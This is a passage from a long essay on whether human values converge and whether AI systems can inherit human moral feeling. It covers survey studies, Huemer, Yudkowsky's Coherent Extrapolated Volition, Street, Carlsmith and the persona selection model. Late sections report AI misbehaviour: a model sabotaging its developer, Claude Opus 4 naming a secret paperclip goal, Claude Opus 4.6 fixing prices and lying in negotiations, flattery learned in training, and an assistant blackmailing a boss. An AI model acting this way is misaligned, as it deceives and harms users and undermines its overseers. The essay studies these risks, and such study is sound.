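Researchers disagree even about whether values are moving in a common direction. Critics of Welzel examined countries that Freedom House, which rates political liberty, had not rated fully free in 1995. They compared surveys at least fifteen years apart and found that the average score for emancipative values had risen only from 0.35 to 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1. Welzel's charts suggested a larger rise because he had plotted re-estimated scores instead of the survey results.

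*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) provides some evidence that social rules have generally loosened. It is based on a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, covering 150 unwritten rules for everyday behavior. But people can become more relaxed about manners without becoming more concerned about strangers.

### A widening spread

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, measured whether countries' values were getting closer together. They used answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part in the World Values Survey at least twice between 1981 and 2022. They chose 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven rounds. For each question, they calculated every country's average answer and then the standard deviation of those averages. The standard deviation rose over time for 27 of the 40 questions,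 which means that countries diverged on those questions.

Countries diverged most over whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are justifiable, and over whether children should learn obedience. Between the first and last rounds, the standard deviation across countries grew by 141% for homosexuality and 42% for obedience. On these seven questions, people in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became more permissive, while averages in Asia and Africa stayed roughly level. Some countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while among Pakistanis, the share rose from 32% to 49%.

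Growing wealth had different effects in different places. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both moved in the direction Inglehart expected, but the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

Meanwhile, neighbouring countries became more alike. The standardised effect of geographical distance on differences in values rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the last. Countries with similar religions also had more similar values, even after Jackson and Medvedev allowed for wealth and location. This suggests that people are adopting values more from societies that are nearby or share their traditions than from the world as a whole.

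The early rounds covered few countries, so adding new ones later could have made values appear to diverge when they hadn't. To check this, Jackson and Medvedev looked at 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not change significantly after that. The divergence has therefore slowed and may have stopped. The World Values Survey lists an eighth wave, which could help to show whether it has.

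The result also depends on the choice of questions. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill mention the study in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group concerned with the long-term future. They say they have not vetted the study and that it is hard to decide which values to include and how to weigh them. The seven most divergent questions concern sex, family, death and obedience, and don't show that people disagree more than before about helping relatives or returning favours.

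Forty years of divergence is also compatible with a shared anchor. Suppose that, in the earlier toy model without its random pushes, two countries both start at 20 on a scale of permissiveness and have the same anchor at 90. One closes half of its remaining distance to the anchor each decade, and the other closes a tenth. After thirty years they are at about 81 and 39, a gap of 42 points. The gap shrinks to 24 points by year 100 and to less than 9 by year 200.

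A third hypothetical country starts at 20, has its anchor at 50 and closes a quarter of the distance each decade. It stays within two points of the slow country for thirty years, although it will never pass 50. Researchers with surveys from only such a period could easily mistake a country with a different anchor for one that is changing slowly, or the reverse.

### Four explanations of agreement

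Some values and institutions have clearly converged over a longer period. Every country has outlawed slavery, and Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have looked bizarre 200 years ago. There are four main explanations for changes like these.

One explanation for convergence is that people share a moral psychology, so as they become safer and learn more about one another's lives, the same emotions lead them to condemn similar things. Some philosophers add that people pursue peace and prosperity out of self-interest, and that the conditions they create happen to encourage empathy.

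Values can also spread through power, trade and pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government intensely pressured it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention that Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after losing the Second World War, and that some countries gave up slave trading under pressure from Britain.

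A third explanation is the logic of cooperation, which could produce similar rules even among agents without human emotions. As trade connects more strangers, more people gain from extending those rules beyond their own group.

Finally, people may agree because they are discovering moral truths, much as astronomers in different countries came to agree about the age of the Earth. This is a form of moral realism, the view that some acts are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks of them.

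These explanations make different predictions about societies that have no contact with one another, about what happens when conditions change, and about minds without human biology.

| Explanation | Isolated societies | When conditions change | A mind without human biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared moral psychology | Similar experiences push values in similar directions | Values follow whatever now triggers the shared emotions | Converges with humans only if it has something that works like those emotions |
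| Power, trade and conformity | Values stay different until contact | Values shift when different groups become powerful or useful as partners | Conforms while it needs approval or fears punishment |
| Logic of cooperation | Similar problems produce similar rules | People drop rules that no longer help them to cooperate | Keeps cooperative rules while it needs partners |
| Moral truth | Early disagreement gives way to slow agreement | Well-founded beliefs survive, even when they become costly | Reaches the same beliefs if it reasons well, but may not act on them |

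More than one explanation can be right for the same change. Pressure explains how a view spreads, but not why the people applying the pressure held that view. Britain could push other countries to give up the slave trade only after enough people in Britain had turned against it.

### Why past agreement may not last

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that present agreement is weak evidence that people will agree in future. People with different worldviews all value health, wealth and freedom, but often because these help them get other things they want. Suppose one person thinks a good life consists only of pleasure, and another thinks it consists of getting what one wants. Today both have reason to support a hospital. If technology allowed people to redesign minds, the first might create beings in constant bliss with hardly any desires, and the second might regard those lives as nearly worthless.

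Pressure to conform can also hide disagreement. Someone who expresses unusual moral views may lose friends or business partners, and a country that does so may face hostility from its neighbours. People often come to believe what they first said for convenience, but agreement of this kind may weaken once they no longer need one another's approval.

Historical accident may also have determined which values spread. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Alternatively, industrial and post-industrial economies may favour liberal values, perhaps because liberal societies become richer. That advantage could vanish if AI systems did all the work and human labour lost its economic value.

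They add that many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. These methods cannot help beings that are unable to speak for themselves, such as the more than 70 billion land animals that factory farms slaughtered in 2025. Digital minds designed never to complain would not protest either, however badly their owners treated them.

These are good reasons to doubt that agreement will extend to every important moral question. But Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people will agree closely enough to create a nearly ideal future, which they think would require getting many details right. An anchor that only kept people away from slavery and torture could be much less precise. The two people who disagree about pleasure and desire can both condemn torture, however much technology improves.

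Whether people converge on one precise ideal or only on a broad range of values also matters for AI. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe three possibilities: almost no convergence between beings with different preferences, convergence among humans alone, or convergence that includes many AI systems and aliens. They think their argument makes convergence among humans alone less plausible, because shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same precise ideal. Something about the world itself, such as the strength of the arguments for the correct moral view, would have to lead people there, and it could influence other minds too. If people converge only on a broad range of values, though, human nature might be enough to keep them within it, and other minds could still end up elsewhere.

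### Huemer's argument from the liberal trend

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks that the historical trend toward liberal values is too widespread to be an accident and too fast to have a biological cause. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) uses "liberal" broadly, for a morality that treats people as equals, respects individual dignity, and opposes needless coercion and violence. As examples of the trend, Huemer cites the abolition of slavery and judicial torture, votes for women, the end of the colonial empires, and a greater reluctance to glorify war. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, whereas about half are now. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3, although Huemer accepts that changing values are only one of the causes.

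He presents those who regard moral values as evolutionary adaptations with three options:

1. Liberal values have always helped people to reproduce. But then it is odd that they became common only in the last few centuries.
2. They have never helped. But then natural selection cannot explain why people hold them.
3. They have recently begun to help. But attitudes changed much too fast for genes to be responsible. The United States abolished its segregation laws in the 1960s, and nobody thinks that racists suddenly began to have fewer children.

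This is a strong argument against the idea that evolution gave people liberal opinions directly, but it does little to weaken the idea that evolution gave them moral emotions, which can produce new opinions in new circumstances.

Huemer considers whether the same genes could make people illiberal when they are poor and insecure, and liberal when they are not. He objects that aristocrats were rich and secure but oppressed everyone else, and that our ancestors never lived in advanced societies, so evolution could not have prepared people for them. His second objection does not work against Buchanan and Powell, because our ancestors often faced the threats in their account. But the aristocrats are still a problem for their theory, and so are the slave-owning planters.

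Huemer also rejects the suggestion that cultures simply drifted in a liberal direction. Opinions on many issues have moved the same way for centuries, in nearly every part of the world, and the changes fit together into one coherent moral outlook. An economist might explain why slavery became less profitable, but would need further explanations for women's suffrage, the end of judicial torture and the spread of democracy.

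His own explanation is that in each generation, some people are slightly less biased than their contemporaries and notice an error, though none of them needs to see the whole truth. They are often writers, politicians or professors, so they have more influence than most. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that governments should tolerate other religions, but he excluded atheists. Once his readers had accepted the smaller change, later reformers could argue for the larger one.

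Huemer argues that if people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and people tend to abolish what they believe is seriously unjust, then the injustice of slavery makes its abolition predictable. He does not claim that injustice physically causes people to abolish slavery. His argument assumes that people can recognise moral truths, an assumption he defends by comparing ethics with mathematics.

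Other philosophers have challenged his claim that the different changes are too much of a coincidence. Opposition to slavery and opposition to racism were closely connected, and American campaigners for racial and sexual equality both appealed to rights. The American Revolution influenced the French one, and India's independence movement inspired others. Societies also imposed values on one another by force or negotiation. As a rough illustration, suppose each of twenty countries is equally likely to move in a liberal or an illiberal direction. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty become more liberal is about one in a million. If seventeen of them copy the other three, the chance is one in eight.

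This weakens Huemer's argument from coincidence considerably, but copying does not explain why the three leading countries changed as they did. *Moral Teleology*, a book on moral progress, attributes the change to cultural evolution, in which societies accumulate and pass on improved rules and institutions. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* raises the simpler objection to realists that people can come to agree for reasons unrelated to evidence or argument.

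The trend may also look more uniform than it was. Huemer says it is hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal, but Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest the huge rise in imprisonment and factory farming as possible examples of moral decline. People also judge the past by modern values, so it is unsurprising that history seems to have moved towards what they believe.

Jackson and Medvedev's results raise a further problem for Huemer, since tolerance of divorce and homosexuality is part of liberalism in his sense. He could reply that some countries are moving more slowly, and that forty years is short compared with the centuries he considers. But a theory that allows for such long delays is hard to test.

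### What would favour shared human nature

The best evidence for a shared psychology would come from societies that gave up the same practice without influencing one another. Trade and conquest have made such cases rare, and the logic of cooperation or the discovery of moral truths could instead explain some of them.

Changes that help the powerless are therefore more informative. Infants, people with severe disabilities and farm animals have little to offer in a bargain and cannot punish those who mistreat them. If many societies came to protect them without outside pressure, cooperation would be a poor explanation, but sympathy and moral truth would both remain plausible. To separate these two, researchers could examine which victims people protect first. Suppose two kinds of animal have the same capacity to suffer, but only one has an expressive face and a cry like a baby's. If people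 consistently protect the expressive animal long before the other, they are probably following their feelings more than an accurate perception of what matters.

It would also help to know what happens after outside pressure ends. Germany and Japan remained democratic long after the Allied occupations, so coercion alone cannot explain their values. But prosperity and close ties with other democracies could explain them just as well as human nature could. A clearer case would be a society that returned to milder punishments after a cruel regime fell, even though it had become poorer and its neighbours remained cruel.

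Minds unlike ours could provide the most direct test. If an AI system had nothing like human emotions and no need for human partners, but still came to share people's moral views and act on them, human nature would not be necessary for convergence. Researchers would have to make sure that the system had worked out those views for itself rather than just copied them from human writing.

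## Would people agree if they reflected for long enough?

Surveys and history show the values people formed, often while misinformed, hurried or under pressure from others. Many philosophers are more interested in what people would value after idealised reflection, with all the facts and unlimited time. Such reflection might resolve today's disagreements between societies or create new ones. Nobody can run this experiment, so the debate is about how reflection works and what people bring to it.

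### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on the wishes humanity would have after such reflection. In his simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in there, but it is in box B. Despite his request, Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

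In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and this belief would grow stronger as he matured. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had matured together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. Agreement would depend on the strength and clarity of people's wishes as well as their number, so a strong and settled preference held by 10% of people might offset a weak and confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons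 nobody today could follow, the AI would have a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with them. Where humanity's wishes remained unpredictable, the AI would leave options open, and if they were too chaotic to extrapolate at all, it would shut down safely.

The proposal therefore needs human wishes to agree only in part, but it relies heavily on human psychology. Yudkowsky argues that people who want to give an AI ten good moral principles are imagining how an attentive human student would understand them. The student has hundreds of other drives that fill in whatever the principles leave out. An AI without those drives might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. Extrapolating from whole human minds would include all of these drives, even those nobody thought to list.

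Yudkowsky saw that this might not be enough. Suppose only 20% of people turn out to be kind after extrapolation. The other 80% might accept a rule that lets anyone with a computer do anything with it, including creating conscious beings and torturing them, because they would lose nothing by it. He called this a real possibility, but he thought programmers who rigged the result to prevent it would be taking over the world. The programmers could keep an off switch, perhaps held by a "Last Judge" who would see the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. He guessed that most people wish to be better than they are, but called his own grounds for this guess "worthless reasoning". The victims in his example are strangers who can offer nothing in return, and the evolutionary case for shared concern is weakest for such strangers.

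### Shared feelings and mistaken facts

David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) gives a reason for optimism about agreement. Hume thought that morality depends on a feeling common to all mankind. A man who calls someone his enemy speaks only for himself, but if he calls the same person vicious, he expects his audience to agree, so he has to appeal to a feeling they share. Hume also thought that people often disagree because they are wrong about what an action will do. The ancients, for example, admired the assassination of tyrants because they believed it freed cities. Later generations stopped admiring it when they learned that it made rulers more suspicious and cruel.

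In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. Advanced AI could correct many such factual errors, along with errors of reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out. If people share the relevant feelings and such errors cause most of their disputes, correcting the errors should bring their views closer together.

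Nobody knows how much disagreement would remain after long reflection. Experiments that give everyone the same facts provide a rough check. In Barrett and colleagues' study, people in Los Angeles and on Yasawa heard the same stories about a poisoned well but gave very different weight to the poisoner's intention. They hadn't reflected for long and might still agree if they did, but no further fact about the well would settle their disagreement.

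Hume also wrote a dialogue about the moral differences between ancient Athens and modern France. To show that common principles lie behind different customs, he compared the two societies to the Rhine and the Rhône, which rise in the same mountains and are pulled by the same gravity but flow in opposite directions. But the rivers also end in different seas, and people who start with the same moral feelings could likewise end up with very different values if their circumstances differ.

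### Bees, lions and moral truth

Charles Darwin considered what would happen if people's feelings were different. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he imagined people raised under exactly the same conditions as hive bees. Unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Darwin thought such creatures would still have a conscience, but it would approve of different things. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would surely look for "a milder solution of the population question". Darwin doubted it, and pointed out that many human societies had used infanticide.

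The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, used similar examples to argue against moral realism. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that circumstances called for killing another man's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them. Street accepts that people can examine an inherited feeling and reject it, but claims that if those feelings had been very different, people's considered moral judgements would have been different too, in roughly corresponding ways.

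Realists then have to say how natural selection is related to the moral truth. If they say there is no relation, Street argues, then forming moral views under the influence of evolution is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Most of our moral judgements would probably be false, unless we had been extraordinarily lucky. A realist may answer that reflection can correct these errors. Street replies that people can test a value judgement only against the facts and their other value judgements. If most of those judgements are wrong, reflection relies on the same kind of errors it is meant to correct.

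Realists could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street thinks this is poor science because a simpler explanation is available. Parents who judged that they should care for their children left more descendants because they cared for them, whether or not the judgement was true. Failing to notice a fire can kill an animal, but realists have not explained how failing to notice an independent moral truth would harm it. The simpler explanation also explains why humans tend to treat outsiders worse, which many people now think is a mistake.

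David Enoch offered realists a reply in 2010. If survival is good, and selection favoured attitudes that promote it, then those attitudes will often point towards what is good, even though our ancestors didn't detect any moral truth. But Street thinks evolution also gave us the belief that survival is good, so her opponents have to assume part of what she questions. She admits that her premises about evolution are partly speculative.

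Even if Street is right about moral truth, people might still agree with one another after long reflection, because they would start from much the same feelings and so could reach much the same values. By the same reasoning, a thoughtful lion would arrive at a more consistent version of a lion's values.

### Whether human values are close enough

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, asks whether human values start close enough together. He begins from a common argument that a powerful AI with slightly wrong values would create a future with almost nothing of value. Two sets of values may favour the same choices among ordinary options, but a system that searches a vast range of possibilities for the best one will find extreme cases where the two sets differ. Researchers often illustrate the result with an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

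How much a small difference in values matters depends on whether more of one good can make up for the lack of another. Suppose someone can divide 100 units of resources among ten goods, one of which is novelty. Anna values all ten equally. Ben values the other nine equally but cares nothing for novelty, so if he is in charge, each of the nine gets about 11.1 units and novelty gets none. If Anna scores a division by adding up the square roots of the ten amounts, her ideal division, with 10 units for each good, scores 31.6 and Ben's scores 30, so she loses only about 5%. If she instead multiplies the ten amounts together, because she thinks a life without novelty is worthless whatever else it contains, Ben's division scores zero.

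Yudkowsky's examples of ruined futures resemble the second case. In one, people repeat a single perfect experience forever because nobody values novelty. In another, they live in pleasant simulations, cut off from reality. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would approve of such futures. If they still approved after reflection, their values would be as bad as a paperclip machine's by Yudkowsky's standards.

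Humans have similar bodies, genes and brains, but Carlsmith calls the claim that their values would reliably converge on reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likens moral theories to train lines that share a track through several stations and then separate. Nearly all moral theories condemn stealing from the poor, but following one to its extreme could mean filling the universe with creatures in drugged bliss, and following another could mean filling it with endless hymns. Even among people who agree that suffering is bad, some would fill the universe with happiness, while those who care only about preventing suffering would prefer it empty. Selfishness can also divide people whose feelings are identical, as with the two fathers who had food for only one family.

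Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create a far better future than a paperclip machine would, and he doubts several of the assumptions that lead to the conclusion that everyone else is just as dangerous. He also thinks that asking what someone would do with complete power over the future is the wrong test, since people have never had to trust one another with that much power. They live together partly through shared values, but also through laws, incentives and limits on what anyone can do alone. A commenter on the essay added that if people with different values were always a threat, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive.

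Comparing people's values helps to test the argument about AI. If small differences between humans would ruin the future, then shared human nature is not enough to make anyone safe with unlimited power. If they would not, some slightly wrong AI values may be tolerable too, depending on which values are wrong and how they combine with the rest.

### How far reflection could take people

People have done very little reflecting so far, which gives Moorhouse and MacAskill another reason to doubt that today's agreement will last. They picture reflection as an at least partly random walk through possible moral views. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but after 100 miles a slight difference in direction can leave them far apart.

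People who came to accept the same moral theory would still have much to settle. Two people who decide that only pleasure matters, for example, still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including some that nobody has ever had. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare relying on shared human preferences to settle such questions to expecting two people to pick the same needle from an astronomically large haystack. People also differ in how they reflect. Some trust their intuitions about particular cases, while others prefer a simple principle even when it has strange results.

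Future technology might let people alter the minds they reflect with. Some might stay as they are, while others enhance their brains or copy their minds into computers and then rewrite them. People might also take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities. Two people who began with nearly the same feelings could soon have very little in common psychologically.

A shared psychology could keep pulling people together through all this only if two demanding conditions held. First, people would have to keep consulting their moral feelings instead of dismissing them whenever they conflicted with a tidy principle. Second, those feelings would have to support similar judgements about cases that no ancestor faced, such as whether it is good to make a million copies of a happy digital mind. In the toy model of an anchor, even a weak pull eventually stops views from spreading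 further apart. But there is no common pull on questions where people have no feelings, or have feelings that point in different directions.

People would also have to preserve the feelings themselves. Someone who cares about others has a good reason to refuse a drug that would end that concern, so sudden large changes may be unlikely, but small ones are harder to resist. A person might slightly reduce their sympathy because it keeps them awake, and later do the same again. If each change left 99% of the sympathy they had before, 100 changes would leave 37% of the original and 500 would leave less than 1%. Each time, they would be a little less troubled by the loss. Reflecting together, as Yudkowsky proposes, might keep people's values close together, but it would not stop a whole group from gradually losing its sympathy.

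### If reflection finds moral truths

If people instead come to agree because reflection leads them to moral truths, biology matters much less, and Sidgwick's superior bee would work out that killing its brothers is wrong. Agreement among people who start with similar feelings is weak evidence for this view. It would be stronger evidence if reflection led them to a moral belief that evolution gave them little reason to hold.

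Concern for everyone's welfare, including that of distant strangers, is one value people might agree on after enough reflection. Dale and Saad report that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution casts doubt on selfish values but not on this impartial concern. That is a serious reply to Street, since natural selection does not obviously explain why anyone would value all people equally. But people may have reached this view by trying to apply an inherited sympathy for those close to them consistently. If so, a mind that began without sympathy might reason just as carefully and never reach it.

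Even if there are moral truths, people may not act on them. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that the correct moral view would seem strange, even alien, to most people. If moral belief necessarily motivates, as internalists hold, people who disliked the view's implications might avoid learning it. If it doesn't, as externalists hold, they might accept the view and carry on as before. For example, if you suspected that years of reflection would leave you with no good reason to put your partner's interests above a stranger's, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. Biology could therefore still matter to what people do, even if moral truth made it matter less to what they believe.

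### What debunking arguments mean for AI

Street's dilemma is one of several evolutionary debunking arguments. Dale and Saad examine what these arguments imply for people who have to decide which values an AI should follow. On the most sweeping version, evolution has left all our values deeply mistaken and we have no way to correct them. If so, developers could not even make a reasonable guess at the right values. Telling the AI to follow whichever moral theory is true would not help, because deciding to do that is itself a value judgement, so the argument applies to it too.

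Dale and Saad think such sweeping arguments are the least plausible, since rejecting one may be more reasonable than giving up so many beliefs. Narrower arguments could still matter in practice, such as those against the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer or the belief that humans matter more than other beings. An argument that undermined the second belief would leave developers unsure how to weigh human interests against those of AI systems. The size of the error also matters, since values that are only roughly right could still lead to tolerable results.

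An AI might find even a bad debunking argument convincing and abandon values that its developers wanted it to keep. Dale and Saad suggest that a system that can lose its values this way would probably be vulnerable to other kinds of failure too. They favour a "parliamentary" approach, in which several moral views would share influence over an AI's values. This would limit the damage if one of the views is mistaken, although someone would still have to decide which views to include.

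In Coherent Extrapolated Volition, people's extrapolated wishes already take debunking into account, because people who knew more would know how their feelings evolved. They might then give up the desire for revenge but keep their love for their children, even though both evolved. But they would rely on their other values to decide which to keep, and creatures with different values might choose differently.

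### Extending concepts in the same way

In a later essay on how AI systems should do philosophy, Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, argues that reasoners can start with the same values and still diverge. People learn words such as "honest" and "harm" from familiar cases and then have to apply them to new ones. Philosophers do this by comparing general principles with intuitions about particular cases and revising one or the other until they fit. Carlsmith suspects that there is often no objectively correct way to do it. People may still want an AI to extend their concepts as they would themselves, which Carlsmith calls "human-like philosophy".

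Suppose two reasoners both believe manipulation is wrong, and agree about every ordinary case of bribery, threats and lies. They consider an AI adviser that says only true things, but can predict exactly which order of facts will change a listener's mind, and uses that order. One reasoner decides this isn't manipulation, because the listener has heard nothing false. The other decides it is, because the adviser chose the order for its effect on the listener, regardless of the merits of the case. Neither has made a mistake about the facts or contradicted an earlier judgement.

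Carlsmith considers manipulation an especially important case, because people may depend on advanced AI systems for advice before they can tell whether those systems are manipulating them. Other cases leave more room for error. An AI with a slightly inhuman idea of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", could extend it to new situations by a slightly inhuman method and still be honest whenever it matters. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognise that killing everyone is wrong, and it could often ask when unsure about a harder question.

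Humans may also extend the same concept in different ways, so Carlsmith does not assume there is one human method for an AI to learn. He expects very advanced systems to understand human methods better than people do. He worries more about whether those systems will use human methods in their own decisions.

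## Can an AI system acquire human moral feeling from human text?

Carlsmith's worry that AI systems may understand human methods without using them applies to feelings as well as concepts. Human writing is full of sympathy, guilt and indignation, but a language model trained on it might learn to describe those emotions very well without feeling them.

### Knowing, representing and being moved

A model might gain three things from text. A property company might, for example, use a model to write to tenants who are behind on their rent, and one tenant might reply that she has lost her job and that her son is ill.

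1. **Knowledge of what people judge right.** The model can predict that most people would think it cruel to evict her this week.
2. **Internal representations of emotions.** Her letter puts the model into an internal state that stands for fear or pity, and the same state occurs when it writes about a frightened character in a story.
3. **Motivation by those emotions.** That state changes what the model does. It becomes more likely to suggest a delay, even though nobody asked for one and the company would lose money.

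Each of these can exist without the next. In Prinz's thought experiment, Mary has read all the great moral philosophers but has no moral feelings, so she has only the first. A novelist can represent a murderer's rage in detail without wanting to hurt anyone.

The argument that human nature anchors values needs the third, motivation. In the earlier toy model, knowledge is like an accurate map showing the human anchor at 0. A system whose own anchor is at 10 could have that map and still settle at 10. The motivation also has to affect how the system revises its values. If it only leads a model to apologise to the tenant before writing the eviction notice, the model's values have not moved closer to human ones.

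The argument does not require the model to be conscious, because a state that grows stronger with evidence of suffering and pushes the model to help would have the same effect on its behavior as pity. A system that is corrigible in Christiano's sense would not need pity if it knew what people value and reliably deferred to them.

### The persona selection model

The most detailed case for inheritance comes from Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they name an idea that others had discussed for several years and develop it in four steps.

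The first concerns what it takes to predict text. In one example, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior job, without knowing he wants the job himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Pretraining contains a vast number of such problems, so a model learns to simulate many kinds of personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems.

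Second, a pretrained model can already work as a crude assistant. Developers give it a text formatted as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", and it predicts what the Assistant would write next. The Assistant is a character in that text, much as David is in the story.

Third, post-training settles what kind of character the Assistant is. On this theory, every training example is evidence about that character. Suppose a model starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the Assistant is an honest adviser rather than a flatterer. Developers then reward it for praising a bad poem, which an honest adviser would do 20% of the time and a flatterer 80%. The odds fall to 9 to 4, and after a second such example to 9 to 16. A flatterer is now the more likely character, so the model may also start to give false reassurance about medical symptoms. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong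 to describe all post-training as weighing evidence, because models also seem to learn some new things during it.

The character's traits largely determine what users see. The model made the character from people it had learned to predict, so the character has a broadly human psychology. This would explain why AI assistants sometimes express frustration or distress although, as far as Marks and colleagues know, nothing in Claude's post-training directly rewards it. They think models may simply copy expressions common in their training text, and don't assume the expressions are authentic.

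If the theory is right, a model can gain some of the third thing on the list. The Assistant's pity would affect its actions, as a character's pity does in a novel. But the model would also inherit many other human traits. Marks and colleagues warn that if it represents the Assistant as someone people have mistreated, it may also represent the Assistant as resentful, which could lead the Assistant to sabotage its developer. They expect dangerous behaviour in AI systems to come from familiar traits such as ambition and paranoia.

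Fictional machines are another problem. When Marks and colleagues began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a remark about its secret goal, the model's continuation gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Human characters also provide few examples of some traits that people may want in an AI system, such as being comfortable with modification or shutdown.

### Values absorbed along with language

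Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, draws a more reassuring conclusion from biology, that language models have neither feelings nor any wish to dominate people. Living things have to keep feeding and repairing themselves, and natural selection has given them internal signals that warn them of danger. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen thinks that even our sense of fairness is partly rooted in such signals. A language model does nothing to keep itself running, so it has no such signals and no drive of its own. Heylighen describes it as having "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values".

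He also thinks a model can hardly avoid absorbing human values, because writers mostly express views that their readers will accept. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly produce something like "morally wrong". The model also couldn't work without such preferences. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^500, or 10^2000, possible 500-word answers, far too many for any computer to compare. The model has to go straight to continuations that resemble what people write, and those tend to be both factually and morally acceptable.

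Heylighen therefore argues that the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any intelligence could have any goal, does not apply to language models. A model asked to maximise paperclip production would not propose using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

This helps to explain why models usually give decent answers, but a plausible continuation depends on what comes before it, so a model can also finish a villain's speech with something cruel. History books and novels are full of rivalry and conquest, so a model could acquire a preference for power from text even if natural selection never gave it one. In a business simulation that Marks and colleagues mention, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Heylighen accepts that an AI assistant might try to save a user's job by blackmailing the user's boss, and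 relies on further training to prevent this. He also says that acquired preferences lack the persistence and flexibility of biological values, both of which an anchor needs.

### Whether learned morality is better than instinct

Some people think a morality learned from writing would be better than the human original. A commenter argued this in response to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) by Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make future AI systems safe if they work like the human brain. The commenter pointed out that for most of history, almost nobody objected to slavery, although many people saw slaves suffer every day. In the commenter's view, concern for everyone's welfare came largely from reasoning, and people today feel it because their culture taught them to, while a model that learns from books gets this reasoned morality directly. The commenter would rather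 have a being with Claude Opus's morality rule the world than a random human.

Byrnes replied that even the most general compassion draws on an inborn feeling. Moral movements appeal to compassion, justice or spite, and none pursues an arbitrary goal such as giving trees an even number of leaves.

Both could be right about humans, since Hume thought that judgement has to correct sympathy but cannot replace it. For AI, the commenter's argument mainly supports the claim that models learn good moral verdicts. Published writing overrepresents views that people are willing to defend in public, which probably makes those verdicts kinder than ordinary human behaviour. But the verdicts may not motivate a model when acting on them would interfere with a task.

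### One brain as a template for another

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human empathy came from a shortcut that isn't available to AI training in the same way. Our ancestors needed to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Other people's brains are complex, but each ancestor had a similar brain to use as a template, so they could pretend to be in someone else's position and see what thoughts followed. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that evolution never fully separated this pretending from people's own feelings, so we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. Their account would explain why the brain works as Preston and de Waal's perception-action model describes, though they admit the real story is probably more complicated.

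A language model begins training without a humanlike brain, a body or a sense of pain. Gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to reduce its errors, has to build a representation of people from scratch. Yudkowsky and Soares compare expecting empathy from such a system to expecting a robot arm to contain blood. Biological arms need blood because of how evolution builds them, but a robot arm runs on electricity.

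They also doubt that developers could make an AI system good by raising it like a child, because upbringing and culture work by acting on human brains. Even intelligent aliens might lack general kindness. If a species became good at mathematics before it lived in large groups, it might calculate exactly how closely its members were related and help them accordingly, without developing a warmth that could extend to anyone.

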